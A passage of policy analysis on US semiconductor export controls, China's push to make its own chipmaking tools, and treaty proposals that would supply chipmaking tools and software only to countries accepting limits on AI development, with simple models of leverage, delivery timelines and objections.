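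But Allen's own evidence shows that fear of controls mattered too. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and Chinese leaders saw this as a turning point. When YMTC began removing American tools the next year, no significant American controls applied to it. Allen accepts that controls made China keener to replace foreign tools, but argues that wanting to do so is not enough. The 2022 controls also took away American parts and expertise that Chinese toolmakers had used to improve.

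Newer figures weaken his case somewhat. By his count, Chinese firms supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, little more than Yole Group's 8% for 2021. Most of the rise to 23.2% must therefore have come in 2024 and 2025, after the controls took effect and fabs opened their lines to local suppliers. Stockpiling may explain part of the rise. Fearing new controls, Chinese fabs bought extra foreign tools in 2023 and 2024. These purchases lowered the domestic share in those years and made the later increase look larger.

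The best evidence on whether export controls cause Chinese companies to innovate more comes from a 2007 US rule that required licences for certain goods China's military might use. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that imported those goods with companies that imported similar goods just outside the rule. The affected companies imported much less of the controlled products. Relative to the others, they also increased research spending by 49%, patents by 41% and patents on related technologies by 65%.

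Unlike Morgan Stanley's count, this study has a comparison group, so it is good evidence that export controls can provoke innovation. It doesn't show whether the new products were any good. Filing a patent is also much easier than building an etch tool that runs for months without drifting, and the 2007 rule didn't target chipmaking in the way the current controls do. Direct evidence about recent controls is still scarce. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) notes this scarcity in research on the finances of affected companies.

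Applied Materials' chief financial officer estimated that American restrictions had closed off about 10% of the Chinese equipment market in fiscal 2024 and more than double that in 2025. Chinese suppliers' share of the market rose by 15 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, so sales that American firms were no longer allowed to make could in principle explain the whole increase. But Japanese and Dutch firms took some of those sales, and Chinese firms also gained at mature nodes, where American tools were still legal.

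China was already trying to replace foreign suppliers, and the controls probably brought this forward by a few years. They don't seem to have put it far ahead of schedule, since by Yole Group's count China missed the government's 2025 target of a 30% domestic share. The motives for switching are also hard to separate. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says that Chinese companies switching to local suppliers of simple chips are guarding against future controls, obeying the government and responding to better products. Fabs buying tools probably have the same motives.

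*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Relaxing the controls would not restore China's old dependence on American suppliers. Chinese fabs would probably buy American tools again for their most advanced lines, where local tools are weakest. Everywhere else the 50% rule would still apply, and after ZTE, Jinhua and YMTC, no Chinese chipmaker is likely to rely on an American supplier if it has a workable alternative at home.

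## Making tools and software conditional on an agreement to halt AI development

American export controls slow China's chipmaking, but China could not end them by changing its AI policy. Several proposals for international AI agreements would instead let only countries that accept limits on AI buy what they need from the chip supply chain.

### What the proposals would control

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and open every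 AI chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators to inspectors.

The draft defines chipmaking equipment broadly, covering lithography, deposition, etch, metrology, testing and advanced packaging. The definition doesn't mention design software, spare parts or servicing, though an annex could add them. Countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial for both chips and tools. Members could trade chips fairly freely as long as the coalition tracked them. But every sale of tools for making AI chips would need the consent of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which would consider how likely the buyer was to divert the tools or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues are stricter about tools because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many.

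Read literally, this clause also covers sales within a member country. Lam would need Beijing's consent to sell an etch tool to an American fab that makes AI chips, and Naura would need Washington's consent to sell one to SMIC. Export controls can't stop Naura from selling to SMIC, but a treaty could cover the Chinese tools that are making those controls less effective.

An earlier proposal attaches the condition to finished chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to govern AI through computing power, without endorsing any particular one. It identifies chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication as steps that a few companies dominate. One idea is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all leading AI chips at market prices and then resell them or rent out access. The reserve might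 decide every six months how many to release, for example by filling only half the orders. Countries would have a reason to take part if the reserve were the main or only source of advanced chips.

Work from 2026 again relies mostly on chips and lithography. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty illustrates the bottlenecks with Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory as examples, but recommends that governments let chipmaking tools in general spread only to "jurisdictions likely to comply with some future verification regime". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies mainly on TSMC's dominance of advanced packaging. It also proposes a presumption of denial for tools going outside the agreement, and suggests that tracking tools as well as chips would strengthen control over fabs.

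A rule that depended on ASML alone would weaken if China's new lithography machines proved good enough for advanced chips. Including etch, deposition and metrology tools would give the coalition other ways to limit production, since a fab needs all of them. Design software licenses let vendors end access after a sale, which suggests that the rule should cover design software too.

### How a conditional rule could work

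The first two parts of the rule below follow the draft treaty. The rest is inferred from how companies sell and service tools.

1. Members can buy tools, parts and software licences, subject to the council's approval of tools for AI chips.
2. Countries outside the agreement can't buy any of these for advanced chipmaking.
3. Each tool sold to a member goes on a register with its serial number and location, and inspectors check that it is still there.
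4. A country that joins regains supply in stages, starting with what the coalition can most easily withdraw again.
5. If a member breaks the rules, suppliers stop new deliveries and licence renewals while inspectors investigate.

Monitoring fills a gap in ordinary export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that controls on AI chips depend on governments being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion, but provide no way to do either. Tools should be easier to track than chips, because there are far fewer of them and they regularly need parts. If a fab reports that an etch tool is in Shanghai but the maker's engineers never see it there, the coalition has a reason to send inspectors. This check works only while the maker still services the tool.

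The same etch tool can make phone chips or AI chips, so inspectors would have to monitor what leaves the fab as well as where the tools are. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. This kind of monitoring has precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

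The order in which access is restored matters because a country could join, equip its fabs and then leave. The draft treaty requires a departing country to give a year's notice and to hand over its advanced chipmaking tools or disable them. The country might refuse, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One-year software licences and quarterly deliveries of parts would therefore be safer early rewards than a hundred new etch tools.

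Access to the tools under the agreement would also be worth less than the same access today, because the draft bans research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, and lets the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. New tools would still be useful for making chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers, and for replacing the AI chips that run existing models. But a government that wanted the tools mainly to catch up in AI would gain little by joining.

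### Why a permanent ban gives less leverage

A target has no reason to comply with a ban that will stay in place whatever it does. Suppose that regaining supply is worth V to the target and that complying costs it c. Let p be the probability that it gets the supply if it complies, and q the probability that it gets the supply even if it refuses. Complying pays only if

(p − q) × V > c

This inequality is a simplification for comparing policies, and the numbers here are invented. With V = 100, c = 60, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the left side is 80, which is more than c, so the target should comply. The target gains nothing by complying under a permanent ban, where p and q are both 0, or under unrestricted sales, where both are 1.

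A permanent ban still has advantages, because it needs no agreement with the target and never supplies tools or software to a country that might later leave such an agreement. It may be the better policy if the aim is only to keep a rival's chip production small. But for a ban to change the rival's AI policy, the rival has to know what would end it.

Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits in 2015. But the United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. A Chinese government considering a similar bargain would probably assume that p is well below 0.9.

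Washington could make its existing chip controls conditional without imposing new ones. It already keeps many advanced tools from China, and it could specify the AI limits and inspections China would have to agree to before the controls were lifted. None of the proposals sets out this step. Congress and the president would have to accept that China, if it complied, would receive tools they now consider too dangerous to sell.

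### How soon each input would matter

The times below are estimates, inferred mainly from the 2025 software ban, YMTC's experience without American servicing, and toolmakers' delivery times. Finished chips are included for comparison.

| Input withheld | What the target keeps | When the loss starts to matter | How fast supply can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Chips already installed | Within months | Weeks to months |
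| Design software | Installed copies until their keys expire, and any unlicensed copies | Months to a few years | Days |
| Parts and servicing | Working tools and stored parts | One to several years | Weeks, or months for badly worn tools |
| New tools | All existing tools | Six to 18 months, as lost growth | A year or more |

New tools take longest to return because the toolmaker has to build them and the fab has to install them. A customer waits about a year for a typical KLA machine. If a ban stopped new orders but let existing ones go ahead, deliveries would continue for about a year. If installation takes three months and the first wafers take three more to pass through the fab, the ban would start to affect chip output after about 18 months. Stopping deliveries as well as orders would shorten this to about six months.

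Even then, the target would keep the chips it had. A country that starts with one unit of computing power and adds one a year has three after two years. If denial halves the additions, it has two, and if denial stops them completely, it still has one. The last column of the next table assumes that a fifth of the existing chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

| Units added each year | Total after two years | Total if a fifth retire each year |
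|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Sastry and colleagues similarly concede that their compute reserve would slow the growth of computing power without taking away what people already have. In a post about countries that stay outside the treaty, MIRI expects those countries' chip stocks to shrink as chips fail and age. At the rate in the table, a stock that received no new chips would shrink by about a third in two years.

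A third is far too little to enforce the draft treaty's training limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that a data centre as powerful as 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours, and one as powerful as 1,000 H100s could do so in 12 days. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Withholding etch tools can give a government a reason to sign the treaty, but only inspectors or a power switch can stop it from using the chips it already has.

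### Objections

AI may advance too quickly for any of this to matter. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, the country that starts with one unit and adds one a year has three units after two years, each worth nine of the original ones, or 27 in all. If denial halves its additions, it has two units, worth 18, and reaches 27 less than four months later. Stopping the additions completely delays the country by one year at the lowest rate, but by only about three months at the fastest.

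These estimates of the delay are somewhat too low, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and denying tools would slow that work too. The draft treaty deals with algorithmic progress mainly by restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues also expect a halt to last for decades, and the supply of tools would matter much more over that period than in the first two years. But withholding tools would work too slowly in an emergency, so if leaders thought dangerous AI was a year away, they would have to begin with chips and data centres.

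Another weakness is that a supplier may trade the control away, as Washington did when it lifted its 2025 software ban in exchange for rare earths. Such trades raise q, the target's estimate of its chance of getting the supply without agreeing. If q is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the left side of the inequality falls from 80 to 50 and refusing becomes the better choice. Congress could write the condition into law, so that a president could restore supply in return for verified AI limits but not for trade concessions on goods such as soybeans or magnets. That would lower q and might also raise p, since the law would bind later presidents to the promise until Congress changed it.

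Allies may defect, since the Dutch and other European governments already object to being told what their companies may sell. They might be more willing to join a treaty that also bound American AI companies, because it would be harder to see as protection for America's lead. The draft also lets the Executive Council admit countries with particular leverage over AI development, and the Netherlands and Japan would be obvious candidates. But the council decides by consensus, so each new member could block a sale or a finding that someone had cheated.

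A country targeted by controls can also stockpile or retaliate, as China has done in response to earlier ones. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips. Announcing a future cut-off encourages stockpiling, whereas offering to lift existing controls gives no new warning. Stockpiling software helps less, because licences expire. To address retaliation, the treaty could also cover minerals, with China promising to supply Japanese carmakers in return for tools. That would make the bargain fairer to Japan but harder to negotiate.

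Finally, the supplier countries would have to accept the halt themselves. China would give up far more by halting if American companies could keep developing AI. If a halt by both countries reduced China's loss from complying from 60 to 20 in the earlier example, China would have reason to comply even if the left side fell to 30. Scher and colleagues say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk. Control over tools can't produce that change in Washington. The Netherlands and Japan could in theory set conditions for American chipmakers, which also need their machines, but they are very unlikely to try because they depend on the United States for their defence.

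Leverage over China would therefore matter most if the United States wanted a halt and China was undecided. If both already wanted one, they would need control of the tools mainly to keep other countries from building their own AI chips. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and its close allies all joined, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. China's progress in toolmaking makes its membership more important, because if China stayed out, a country that Lam and Tokyo Electron refused to supply could buy from Naura.
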